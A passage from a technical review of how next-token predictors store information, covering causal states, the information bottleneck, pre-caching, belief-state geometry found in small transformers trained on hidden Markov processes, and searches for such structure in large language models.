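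Even when there are few states, a generator may need fewer bits of memory than a predictor. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) studies sequences in which each bit depends only on the one before. Suppose each bit repeats its predecessor with probability 0.55. A predictor has to remember the last bit, which takes 1 bit of memory because 0 and 1 are equally common. Remembering it reduces the predictor's uncertainty about the next bit by only 0.007 bits.

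A generator can avoid most of this memory requirement. After it emits a bit, a private random draw determines whether the next bit will be a copy of that bit or a fresh coin toss. Nine times in ten it will be a fresh toss, so the generator can discard the last bit immediately. This scheme, due to Löhr, has three states, but the generator spends most of its time in one of them, so their entropy is only about 0.57 bits. Ruebeck and colleagues found the smallest possible generator, which needs even less memory. A predictor can't use this method because the tokens it has seen contain no information about the private draw.

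A predictor that rounds its beliefs can make useful predictions with modest memory, even where exact prediction would require keeping track of infinitely many beliefs. Feng and Meng consider an alarm whose rate depends on a hidden regime. The regime persists at each step with probability 0.8, and the chance of an alarm is 0.1 in one regime and 0.9 in the other. An observer with 29 memory states, or 5 bits, can give the probability of any future event to within about 10% of its true value, however far ahead the event lies. Each update shrinks the difference between two beliefs, so old rounding errors fade. Their proof covers any hidden Markov model that the observer knows, provided it has finitely many states and every transition has positive probability.

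The same paper reports that generating text can take more memory than answering questions about it. This is consistent with the result on private random draws, because the generator here has no private randomness. Its output determines its state, so it has to work from a rounded belief at every step, and the errors add up. For a continuation of 10,000 symbols, with the same 10% tolerance over the whole continuation, the paper's construction uses 3,139 states. If the generator may draw a hidden regime once and then run the original process, 31 are enough. The dependence on length also disappears if the permitted error is a fixed amount per token, which is how pretraining loss measures error.

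### The information bottleneck

Exact equivalence is a poor fit for natural language. Even the "last" and "final" versions of the sentence about Omar's train belong to different causal states, because "last train" is a little more likely to appear in a text where it has already appeared. Probably very few distinct passages of real text share a causal state. An abstraction that merges anything of interest therefore has to lose some predictive information, and the theory needs a way to set how much.

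Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, supply one. They start with an input X and a target Y, and look for a summary Z of X that minimises

I(Z; X) − β I(Z; Y)

I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term measures how much the summary keeps of its input, and the second measures how much it reveals about the target. β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0, only compression matters, so the best summary maps every input to the same point. As β grows, the summary keeps finer distinctions between inputs, as long as they bear on the target. The researcher has to choose the target, which determines what information is relevant. For speech, the target could be the words or the speaker's identity.

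For prediction, X is the past and Y is the future. Take the first two tokens of the Zero-One-Random process as the past and the next two as the target. A summary that keeps "10" and "01" apart stores 0.67 bits more than one that merges them, and retains 0.44 bits more about the target. Keeping them apart is therefore better when β exceeds about 1.5. If the target is only the next token, keeping them apart adds no information about it, so merging is better at any finite β.

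A summary of the past can be much simpler if it gives up a little predictive information. In *Structure or Noise?*, Still and Crutchfield (2007) applied the method to a binary source with infinitely many causal states, using pasts of five symbols and futures of two. At those lengths, six states captured all the predictive information, four kept 99.5% of it, three kept 98% and two kept 91%.

Causal states reappear at the other extreme, where no predictive information may be lost. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, identified them with the limit of large β, and Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, worked out the proof for time series. They put the cost on memory instead, and maximise

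I(Z; future) − λ I(past; Z)

where λ is 1/β. In the best solution, a past goes to state z with a probability proportional to P(z) · exp(−D/λ). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the future as that past predicts it and the future as state z predicts it. As λ shrinks towards 0, any state with a larger D than the best available one drops out. With no limit on the number of states, the best available D is zero, and it belongs to the state that predicts exactly what the past itself predicts. Every past therefore ends up in its causal state.

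This holds only in the limit as λ approaches 0. When λ is exactly 0, memory carries no penalty, and Still and colleagues show that all sufficient summaries tie, however much else they store. Any positive penalty, however small, breaks the tie in favour of the causal states. The next-token loss does not penalize what the activations store, so any pressure on a trained network to discard unneeded information must come from elsewhere.

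## What the training loss makes a transformer store

A transformer's loss can exceed the entropy of the text because its final state, the vector from which it computes the next-token probabilities, lacks information that the context contains, or because the output step uses the state badly. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, writes the excess as an exact sum, following earlier work by Silva and colleagues:

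loss − entropy = I(next token; context | state) + E[D(p ‖ q)]

The first term is the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the state. It is zero exactly when the state is sufficient for the next token. In the second term, p is the best prediction the state allows, q is the model's actual prediction, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Neither term measures what the state contains beyond information about the next token.

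### The cost of merging two contexts

For a model that gives two contexts the same state, the best prediction is the average of their true next-token distributions, weighted by how often each context occurs. The expected cost is

E[D(p_context ‖ p_average)]

Hong proves that no output step, however elaborate, can avoid this cost.

Suppose a programming library has renamed a function. After one version number, the next token is "load" 99% of the time and "open" 1% of the time. After the other version number, which is equally common, the odds are reversed. A model that merges the two cases can do no better than even odds, at a cost of

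0.99 · log₂(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log₂(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.92 bits

per occurrence. If the output step gives odds of 60 to 40 instead, an error that Chedid uses as an illustration, the cost rises by another 0.03 bits. A better output step would save the 0.03 bits, but only separate states can save the 0.92.

Suppose one or the other of these version numbers appears once in a million tokens. Merging them then adds only about a millionth of a bit per token to the average loss. But over a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, keeping them apart would save nearly 14 million bits. Writing down the rule would take far fewer, so the distinction is well worth learning by the standard of minimum description length.

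However, training adjusts the weights one batch at a time. A batch of a million tokens contains about one of these cases, and the update averages its effect with those of all the other tokens. The rule also competes for the network's capacity with patterns that reduce the loss more. This fits the experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which models failed to learn facts that appeared less often than some threshold.

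The average can also hide large errors. If the newer version is 99 times as common as the older one, merging them raises the loss by an average of only 0.06 bits per occurrence. Nearly all of that comes from the older version, where the loss rises by 5.5 bits every time.

Frequency also matters for contexts that should be merged. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) proves that, in its setting, two tokens that occur in identical contexts have identical embeddings when prediction is perfect. When prediction is imperfect, the distance between their embeddings depends on the size of the error and on how common the two tokens are. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats rare tokens.

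### How later tokens shape earlier activations

By this measure, merging "10" and "01" in the Zero-One-Random process loses nothing, and dropping Omar's name just before "bus" loses almost nothing. Yet a transformer can learn to store information that doesn't help predict the next token, because it is trained on all positions jointly.

When the model predicts a name twenty tokens after "Omar", attention reads vectors that the network computed at earlier positions. Backpropagation, which works out how to change each weight, follows the same paths in reverse. An error at the later position can therefore change how the network computes the earlier vectors.

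Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways an earlier vector could help a later prediction. In pre-caching, the network computes features for use at later positions, even though they are irrelevant to the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help predict the next token also happen to be useful later. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" transformers, in which later positions can still use earlier vectors, but errors at later positions don't affect how the network learns to compute those vectors. These models can't learn to pre-cache, so their earlier vectors can help later predictions only through features learned for predicting the next token.

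They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. Each position supplies a random number x. The correct output is usually x, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. A two-layer network does best if it computes each sine at the position where the number appears, although the sine is of no use there. The network learned to do this with ordinary training, even at p = 0.01, when about 90% of the sines are never needed. The ordinary model's error was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

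The difference was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary version reached a loss of 3.28 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the myopic version 3.40. A version without access to earlier positions reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Ordinary training also sacrificed little next-token accuracy to prepare for later tokens. A model that read earlier positions from a frozen ordinary model, and whose own computation was optimized only for the next token, improved the loss by only 0.02 nats.

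Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. In the Pythia family, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened as models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Those runs started from models that had already been pretrained in the ordinary way, so they do not show what a large model would learn if trained myopically from the start.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) give another explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature where that feature helps predict the next token, it will tend to compute it where it doesn't help too.

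Researchers split each training update into a direct part, a pre-cached part and a shared part, and estimated how much each contributed to a given feature. One test used a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The direct part had no measurable effect on how the network encoded these squares, but the pre-cached and shared parts both helped. Probes could read these squares from the activations, so the network had stored more than it needed to predict the next token, but the probes were less accurate than on squares that did affect the next move.

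Rofin and colleagues also trained small models on simple children's stories. The myopic models had a much higher loss than the ordinary ones (3.29 against 2.53), although they encoded parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well. The gap in loss is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, perhaps partly because Rofin and colleagues used a stricter form of myopia. They also stopped later errors from adjusting the weights with which attention reads earlier vectors, which Wu and colleagues allowed. The texts and models differed too, so neither gap is a reliable estimate for language models in general.

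In Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter language model from Google, they then looked for features whose removal disturbed later predictions much more than the prediction of the next token. Many of these features related to code or other formal structure. But these features were less useful than others for predicting tokens up to five places ahead. Much of the information about later tokens that researchers can read from a model is therefore probably a by-product of predicting the next one.

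Sometimes the next token depends on a later word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the upcoming word "accountant". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found features that represent the upcoming word in Qwen3 models. Switching them off made the correct "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, whereas the two smallest models always chose "a". Representing "accountant" early lowers the loss on the next token, so pre-caching isn't needed to explain it. In rhyming couplets, the models often chose a rhyme in advance but seldom wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it.

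The data also affects how far ahead the stored information reaches. In *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information small transformers' activations carry about future tokens. The activations carried information about distant tokens when the task required it, as in finding a path through a graph. For text generated from a formal grammar, the information was mostly about the nearest tokens. Training the models to predict several tokens at once changed this only modestly.

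### A perfect predictor without a belief state

Pre-caching gives a network a reason to store information about the rest of the text, but the network can reach the lowest possible loss without putting that information into its final state. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, prove this with a language that has only two texts, ACA and BCB, both equally common. (They use "belief state" for any summary from which one could generate the whole continuation with the right probabilities.)

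The letter after the first is always C, so a model can assign the same final vector to "A" and "B" without increasing its loss. At the next position it has to distinguish "AC" from "BC", which it can do because attention gives it access to the first letter. Its total loss is one bit, from the unpredictable first letter, and this is the minimum possible. Yet its final vector after the first letter contains no information about how the text will end.

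A recurrent network could not merge "A" and "B" in this way, because "AC" and "BC" would then share a state too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer's ability to look up past tokens removes the pressure to compress them into one state. They propose restoring that pressure by also training the model to predict its own next state.

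Predicting several future tokens does not solve the problem if the model predicts each one separately. Hu and colleagues show this with the texts DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. D means the next two letters are the same, and S means they differ. After either opening, the second letter is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the third. A model that predicts each letter separately can therefore treat D and S as the same without predicting either letter any worse, even though no pair of letters follows both.

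These existence proofs show that a perfect predictor can lack a belief state in its final vector, but not that trained models usually do. They also do not determine what the rest of the network contains. In the language of ACA and BCB, some earlier layer at the first position must preserve the letter for attention to retrieve it later, so a researcher who looked only at the final vector would miss it.

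### What the loss leaves undetermined

Even if a model's final state is sufficient, the loss does not determine which numbers represent it. Suppose the model multiplies its final state, a vector z, by an output matrix U to get a score for each token. Replacing z with Gz and U with UG⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the scores unchanged because UG⁻¹Gz = Uz. Hong calls this a gauge freedom, a physics term for a change of description that alters nothing measurable.

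The training loss does not determine what a single coordinate stands for or how far apart two states are. One model might store the evidence for "bus" in one coordinate and the evidence for "taxi" in another, while a second model stores their sum and their difference. With suitable output matrices, both models make identical predictions. Stretching one direction a hundredfold could move two neighbouring states far apart, but a matching change to the output matrix would leave the predictions unchanged. An invertible linear change of coordinates does preserve whether two states are equal and whether a linear probe can read a property from them.

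*All or None* (2024) restates an earlier result about two models that produce the same next-token distributions. If their final-state vectors have the same number of dimensions and vary enough across contexts, one model's vectors are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. The result does not extend to earlier layers, where the two models could compute quite different things.

A perfect predictor may also store content that doesn't affect its output. Hong constructs a state with two parts, one that is sufficient to predict the next token and one that drifts at random. The output matrix doesn't use the drifting part, so the loss is as low as it can be. The extra content causes problems only if a system runs the state forward for several steps without reading new tokens. The expected squared error in the drifting part then grows in proportion to the number of steps.

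A real model's final state has less room for content that doesn't affect the current prediction. The vocabulary usually has many more entries than the state has dimensions, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that, when the output matrix has full rank, the output probabilities determine the final state up to a linear transformation. Any change in that state must then change some probability, if only slightly, so such content would have to be stored in earlier layers.

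### Where compactness could come from

The next-token loss rewards a transformer for keeping information that helps prediction (sufficiency), but does not by itself reward it for discarding the rest (minimality). If the trained model's internal states are compact, the cause must be the architecture, limited capacity or the training process.

The transformer architecture practically rules out compressing text by mapping different prompts to exactly the same final vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They show that the distance between two prompts' final vectors is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that can be zero only on a vanishingly small set of weight settings. Random initial weights fall outside that set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. The team found no identical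 pair in billions of comparisons across six language models, and could reconstruct a prompt exactly from the vectors at every position of one layer.

Strictly speaking, then, a trained transformer does not merge contexts, and training would only approximate the shared vector for "A" and "B". Abstraction in such a network has to be a matter of degree. The network shrinks some differences between contexts, or positions them, so that they hardly affect its predictions.

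The width of the residual stream sets only a loose limit on how much of the context a transformer can keep. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs fewer than 16 bits. In principle the vector could encode a passage of more than 4,000 tokens, though the amount that later layers could use is certainly far smaller. For short contexts, width alone does not force a network to discard anything. Limited capacity in the weights does not force it to either, because a general rule can ignore irrelevant details that remain in the activations.

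*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised model in which training can place the vector for each context anywhere. In this model, the vectors for contexts followed by the same set of next tokens converge when projected onto a suitable subspace. Experiments with synthetic data and small language data sets were consistent with this result.

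A later experiment tracked this kind of merging during training. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on 800 inputs, each combining a unique identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of one of four shapes. The model had to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Early in training, the vectors for red inputs resembled one another, even though "red circle" and "red square" are unrelated labels under the loss. With more training, especially in the larger models, the vectors for inputs with the same label drew together and the eight groups became more evenly spaced. The final vectors had lost most of the information about the identification numbers, as a minimal summary should, but the resemblance between red inputs had also faded.

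The network made only one prediction per input in this experiment, so keeping colour as a separate property could not help it predict later tokens. Signs of colour could still remain in the intermediate layers. The collapse also occurs as the training loss approaches zero. The loss cannot get that low in a single pass over ordinary text, so a language model may stay closer to the earlier arrangement.

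## Belief states found inside trained transformers

The training loss does not determine how much of the past a transformer's activations carry, so researchers have to measure it. If they generate the training data from a small hidden Markov model, they can measure it exactly by calculating an ideal observer's belief state after every context and comparing it with the activations. In 2024, Shai and colleagues made this comparison for two processes. Later papers have examined how networks compute belief states, how compactly they store them, and whether anything similar exists in models trained on ordinary text.

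### The Mess3 fractal

The Mess3 process has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, one for each state. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or either of the other two tokens with probability 0.075 each.

An observer who has seen no tokens gives each state a probability of 1/3. After an A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). After A then B, it is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), and after B then A, it is (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). Any state can emit any token, so the observer never becomes certain, and longer contexts keep producing new beliefs. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Updating on a token shrinks the triangle towards the corner for the state that most often emits it. Applying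 the three tokens' updates repeatedly, in every order, produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream on Mess3 sequences of up to ten tokens. The network received only the tokens, never the states. The team then ran every possible sequence through it, recorded the residual stream after the last layer at each position, and fitted a linear regression:

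belief ≈ W · activation + c

The regression used the same matrix W and vector c for every context, so it had 195 adjustable numbers to match the beliefs for 88,572 contexts. The projected activations reproduced the predicted fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression from 64 dimensions might produce the fractal by chance, so the team ran several controls. They fitted the regression to checkpoints from training and found that the fractal emerged gradually, with the error falling along with the network's loss. The error hardly changed when they fitted the regression to a random 20% of the contexts and tested it on the other 80%. They also shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, which preserves the target shape but breaks its connection with the activations, and every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

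However, Mess3 can't show whether the network stores more than its next prediction, because the belief can be calculated from the next-token probabilities. The probability that the next token is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A, and the same formula holds for B and C. A network that encoded only its next prediction would therefore pass all of these tests.

### The Random-Random-XOR process

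The team's other process separates the two. It is the source described earlier, which emits two random bits and then a third showing whether they differ. It has five hidden states, and an observer who joins at an unknown moment can reach 36 different beliefs about the current state, many of which give the same odds for the next token.

The regression failed on every single layer of a transformer trained on this process, including the final one. It succeeded on the activations of all layers at a position, joined into one vector. This fits the earlier proof that a perfect predictor's final vector can lack information about the rest of the text, as long as another layer keeps it.

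The researchers then compared distances between pairs of beliefs. Distances between the projected activations tracked distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), but tracked distances between the next-token distributions with an R² of only 0.31. The 0.95 is more informative, because the regression could not have recovered the beliefs from a network that stored only next-token distributions. The 0.31 follows almost automatically once the projected activations match the true beliefs, because the weak relation between beliefs and next-token distributions is a property of the process itself.

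The evidence is slightly weaker than for Mess3. The joined vector has at least 256 coordinates, and this process allows fewer than 1,300 distinct contexts of up to ten tokens, so the regression had much more freedom to fit. Shai and colleagues describe held-out and shuffled controls only for Mess3. However, they found that the fit improved for both processes as the network's loss fell, which would be unlikely if the fit came only from the regression's freedom.

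The task does not require a linear encoding. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, that predicts the Random-Random-XOR process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear encoding that gradient descent found is therefore a result of training and does not follow from the theory of optimal prediction.

### What a linear readout shows

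A successful regression shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the belief, but not that training put the belief there. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) describes small transformers trained on a process with four hidden states, in three versions that differ in how clearly the tokens reveal the state. Regression recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93. But it did about equally well on transformers with random, untrained weights, and as well or better when given just the last four tokens and no network. If a belief depends mostly on the last few tokens, regression can recover it from any network that mixes those tokens into its activations. Training stopped once the loss came within 0.02 nats of the optimum, and longer training might have separated the trained networks from the untrained ones. The Mess3 fit did improve with training, so this objection doesn't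 refute that result, but for other networks, an R² without an untrained control is little evidence that training produced the belief states.

A readout also may not reflect anything the network uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the network Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3. They moved its activations along the directions a regression had identified until the readout gave a chosen belief, then checked whether the next-token probabilities changed to those implied by that belief.

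The readout fitted with ordinary regression, the kind Shai and colleagues used, was nearly perfect, but steering along it barely affected the output. More than 90% of the regression's weight lay on a single direction in which the activations hardly vary. Testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem, because the readout also decoded new contexts accurately.

The team then used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and chose the penalty size that made steering work best. This made the readout error about 40 times larger but cut the steering error to about a hundredth of its earlier value, and the outputs changed mostly as predicted. The network therefore uses something like the belief. But the triangle recovered this way was visibly distorted, so the near-perfect fractal in the original paper shows what a regression can extract rather than the directions that drive the output.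 Some distortion is perhaps to be expected, since a transformer's output step works with logarithms of probabilities, while the triangle is drawn in probabilities.

Neither kind of regression shows how the network computes a belief. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network contains a mechanism for Bayesian updating, the step-by-step rule an ideal observer follows.

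### How attention approximates belief updating

Exact updating is sequential because each belief depends on the one before it. A transformer layer instead processes all positions at once, and attention can only add together contributions from earlier tokens. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out the best such sum and compares it with one-layer transformers trained on Mess3.

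Their approximation begins with the belief before any tokens, π, and adds an independent correction for each token. For Mess3, it is

approximate belief = π + Σₙ (1 − 3x)ⁿ · Δ(zₙ)

Here zₙ is the token n places back, and Δ(z) is the change in belief that z would cause if it were the only token and had just arrived. The hidden state moves to each other state with probability x, so old tokens lose influence faster when the hidden state changes more often.

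In one setting, x = 0.15 and a token matches the state with probability 0.6. After A and then B, the sum gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), close to the exact belief of (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The sum is less accurate when a token repeats. After a long run of As, it gives 0.93 for state A, whereas exact updating levels off at 0.82. This happens because adding the corrections treats each A as new evidence, even though the earlier As had already made the next one likely.

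The trained networks followed this formula closely. The attention weight on a token was multiplied by roughly 1 − 3x with each step back, regardless of which tokens the context contained. The vectors that attention added for the three tokens pointed towards the corners of a triangle. After attention, the activations formed the fractal that the formula predicts, which differs from the fractal of exact beliefs. The feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, then transformed it into nearly the exact one.

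The most impressive prediction is for values of x above 1/3, where the process is less likely to stay in its current state than to move to any given other state. There, 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's influence changes sign with every step. A single attention head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head did predict worse, and they formed an incomplete triangle. Networks with two heads solved the problem by using one head to add corrections and the other to subtract them.

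No theory yet explains why the formula fits less well when the probability that a token matches the state is below 0.2 or above 0.6, why the embeddings at the first two positions point the opposite way from the prediction, or how the feed-forward network does the bending. Still, Piotrowski and colleagues have shown that a network can get close to the ideal belief by recomputing it at every position from the tokens themselves, without carrying a belief forward from token to token.

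One can also describe such a network as a linear predictor over recent tokens. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state hidden Markov model. They found that attention gathered the last few tokens, and that the output weights then almost exactly matched the best linear predictor for a window of eight tokens. If the network tracks a belief by summing corrections, one for each token and fading with distance, that sum is also a linear function of recent tokens. For processes this simple, tracking a belief and weighting the last few tokens correctly may therefore be nearly the same computation.

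### Five factors in ten dimensions

A belief state assigns a probability to every possible joint state of the world. If the world consists of several independent parts, the number of joint states is the product of the number of states each part can take, so a belief state can be very large. Shai and colleagues asked in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) whether a transformer represents such a belief in full or breaks it into parts.

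Suppose an observer believes that one hidden switch is on with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. If nothing in the tokens links the switches, their four joint states have probabilities 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02, the products of the separate probabilities. A joint representation varies in three dimensions, because the four probabilities must sum to 1, while a factored one needs only the two numbers 0.9 and 0.8 and loses no information. The difference grows quickly with the number of switches.

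The experiment used five factors, each with a three-dimensional state that varies in two dimensions. Three were Mess3 processes, and the other two were Bloch Walks, generators from quantum theory that no finite hidden Markov model can reproduce. At each step, every factor emitted a sub-token, and the researchers replaced each combination of five sub-tokens with a single arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 432. The data did not mark these tokens as combinations. A joint belief over the five factors varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored belief varies in 5 × 2 = 10.

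The team measured how many dimensions account for 95% of the variance in the activations. A joint representation would need about 135. In the trained networks, that number started at about 100, fell below 10 early in training, and then settled at 11. The result held in networks with a 480-dimensional residual stream, which is more than large enough for a joint representation. Linear regression recovered the state of each factor, and the factors came to lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Even the token embeddings, which the network looks up before any attention, had only about 12 substantial dimensions, arranged by sub-token.

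The networks also factored their states when each factor's behaviour depended on the sub-tokens of the factors before it. A factored belief still loses no information, because the observed token contains all the sub-tokens through which the factors influence one another.

In a further set of runs, factoring did lose information, because the researchers replaced each token, with some probability, by a random one. A token that looks implausible for the first factor is more likely to be noise, so it is also weaker evidence about the second. The beliefs about different factors therefore become correlated, and a factored representation cannot represent the correlation. Yet at every noise level, up to a replacement probability of one half, the activations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they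 later expanded slowly as the network recovered the predictive information it had been missing.

This is the strongest evidence so far that training favours compact states, because the loss doesn't reward compactness and the wider networks didn't need it. It also shows that compactness can reduce accuracy. In the noisy runs, the compact state was not a sufficient statistic, but a network trained with little noise, or whose training stopped early, would still have kept it.

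Shai and colleagues interpret the result as an inductive bias, a built-in tendency of the architecture and training procedure towards factoring. But gradient descent might learn the factors first simply because tracking each one separately probably gives most of the available reduction in loss, with the correlations giving the rest. Either way, the effect depends partly on architecture. A small recurrent network also ended up with about 10 dimensions, but doubling its width from 32 to 64 raised the number to about 16, even though the network was still too small to represent the full joint belief.

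Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about abstraction. First, the state of each factor corresponds exactly to the odds for that factor's next sub-token, as in Mess3, so the experiment doesn't test whether networks store information about the more distant future. Second, counting the dimensions that hold 95% of the variance ignores the remaining 5%. Emneby and colleagues found that directions with almost no variance can contain enough information for a regression to decode the belief nearly perfectly. The networks may well have retained much more about their contexts than 11 dimensions suggest, in directions with too little variance to be counted.

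### Looking for belief states in natural text

Nobody can write down the hidden Markov model behind English, so nobody can calculate the true belief states to compare with a language model's activations. A belief over all the hidden states of natural language would also need far more dimensions than any residual stream has, so a language model could hold it only in compressed form. The small experiments do not show what that form would be.

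One way around the problem is to give an ordinary language model artificial data. Dai and colleagues fed sequences from 75 hidden Markov models to 12 pretrained models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, without further training. As the context grew, the predictions usually approached those of an ideal observer who knew the process. However, no single algorithm, whether it updated a belief state or fitted a predictor to a window of recent tokens, matched the models in every setting. The models can evidently learn a hidden process from examples in the prompt, but they do not appear to use one general method.

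*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used data closer to natural text. Jerpelea had the small language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations in one of eight directions. These directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A hidden variable with eight values arranged in a ring determined the direction at each token. From one token to the next, it kept its value with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. The documents read like ordinary, if rambling, prose, but an observer who knows the model and the rules for the hidden variable can calculate the exact belief about its value.

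Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on these documents alone. A regression from its activations recovered the ideal belief with an R² of 0.49, far lower than in the toy experiments. It identified the hidden value correctly at 58% of tokens, against 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. A control model, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any other value with equal probability, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the readout therefore comes from recognising the current style of the text. Only the remaining 0.08 suggests that the model had learned how the variable moves. As expected, this difference disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at the part of each document before the first move.

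The average activations for the eight values also contained a ring in the right order. Of the 2,520 possible orderings, the true one fitted best, but it explained only 38% of the variation between the averages. Jerpelea did no interventions, so we don't know whether the model uses any of this for prediction.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on real text, without knowing in advance what they would represent. Levinson took 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features from one layer, grouped those that point in similar directions, and looked for groups whose combined activity fills a simplex (a triangle for three hidden states, a tetrahedron for four). On a toy process with five hidden factors, the method found all five, with an average R² of 0.61. On Gemma, it produced 13 candidate clusters, along with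 three control clusters from random groupings of features that passed the same geometric screening.

A triangle alone is weak evidence of a belief state, because three features that are active in three different kinds of text will also form one. If the position inside the triangle encodes a belief, it should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the cluster. Levinson tested this separately for positions near the corners, where one feature might be enough, and for positions in the interior, where a mixture should matter most. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one test, and two passed both.

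According to the caption of the paper's results table, one control cluster passed the interior test, but the table's rows and the main text show that all three controls failed both tests. Going by the rows and the text, five of the 13 candidate clusters passed and none of the three controls did. This is weak evidence of a difference because there are so few controls. If control clusters passed at the same rate as candidates, all three would still fail about 23% of the time.

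The comparison with a single feature is also a rather easy test, because a position in a triangle combines information from several features. One of the two clusters that passed both tests has 26 features, mostly related to code, mathematics and technical writing. Levinson acknowledges that this cluster may have passed because it pools several unrelated distinctions.

Levinson also steered the model towards each corner of a cluster and had another language model judge whether the continuation matched that corner's description. Levinson could run this check on only one of the five clusters that had passed the predictive test, because the other four had corners that the judge could not reliably recognise even in unaltered text. That cluster scored 0.419, the highest score. But the three controls scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358, and the best of them beat all seven of the other candidates that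 Levinson steered.

This best-supported cluster seems to concern grammatical person, with corners for the third, first and second person. It passed the predictive test only near the corners. The judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner, which seems to be a default where most examples end up. Without that corner, the triangle reduces to a line between first-person and third-person text. Levinson excluded two-cornered shapes from the search because they cannot be distinguished from an ordinary linear feature, and this cluster may be only such a feature.

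Confirming that any of these clusters encodes a belief would require text in which the hidden variable's value is known at every token. Jerpelea's corpus provides these values, but only for a variable that Jerpelea added to it.

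## What large language models keep and what they discard

Researchers can estimate how much information a network's activations contain about its input and about what comes next, even without knowing the hidden variables behind the text. On the information bottleneck view, a good summary keeps little of the input beyond what it needs to predict the target. Long before anyone measured a large language model, researchers disagreed about whether training pushes networks towards such summaries, and much of the disagreement came from how they measured the information.

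### The dispute over a compression phase

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 bits each into two classes. Every hidden neuron applied the tanh function, which outputs values between −1 and 1. To estimate how much information a layer carried about the input, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into.

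Their measurements showed two phases. At first, each layer's information about the class rose. Then, over a much longer period, its information about the input fell, until the layers were close to the information bottleneck bound. They attributed this second phase to the randomness of training on small batches, and believed it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe and colleagues (2018) reproduced the result, then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more widely used function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the ReLU layers, information about the input only rose.

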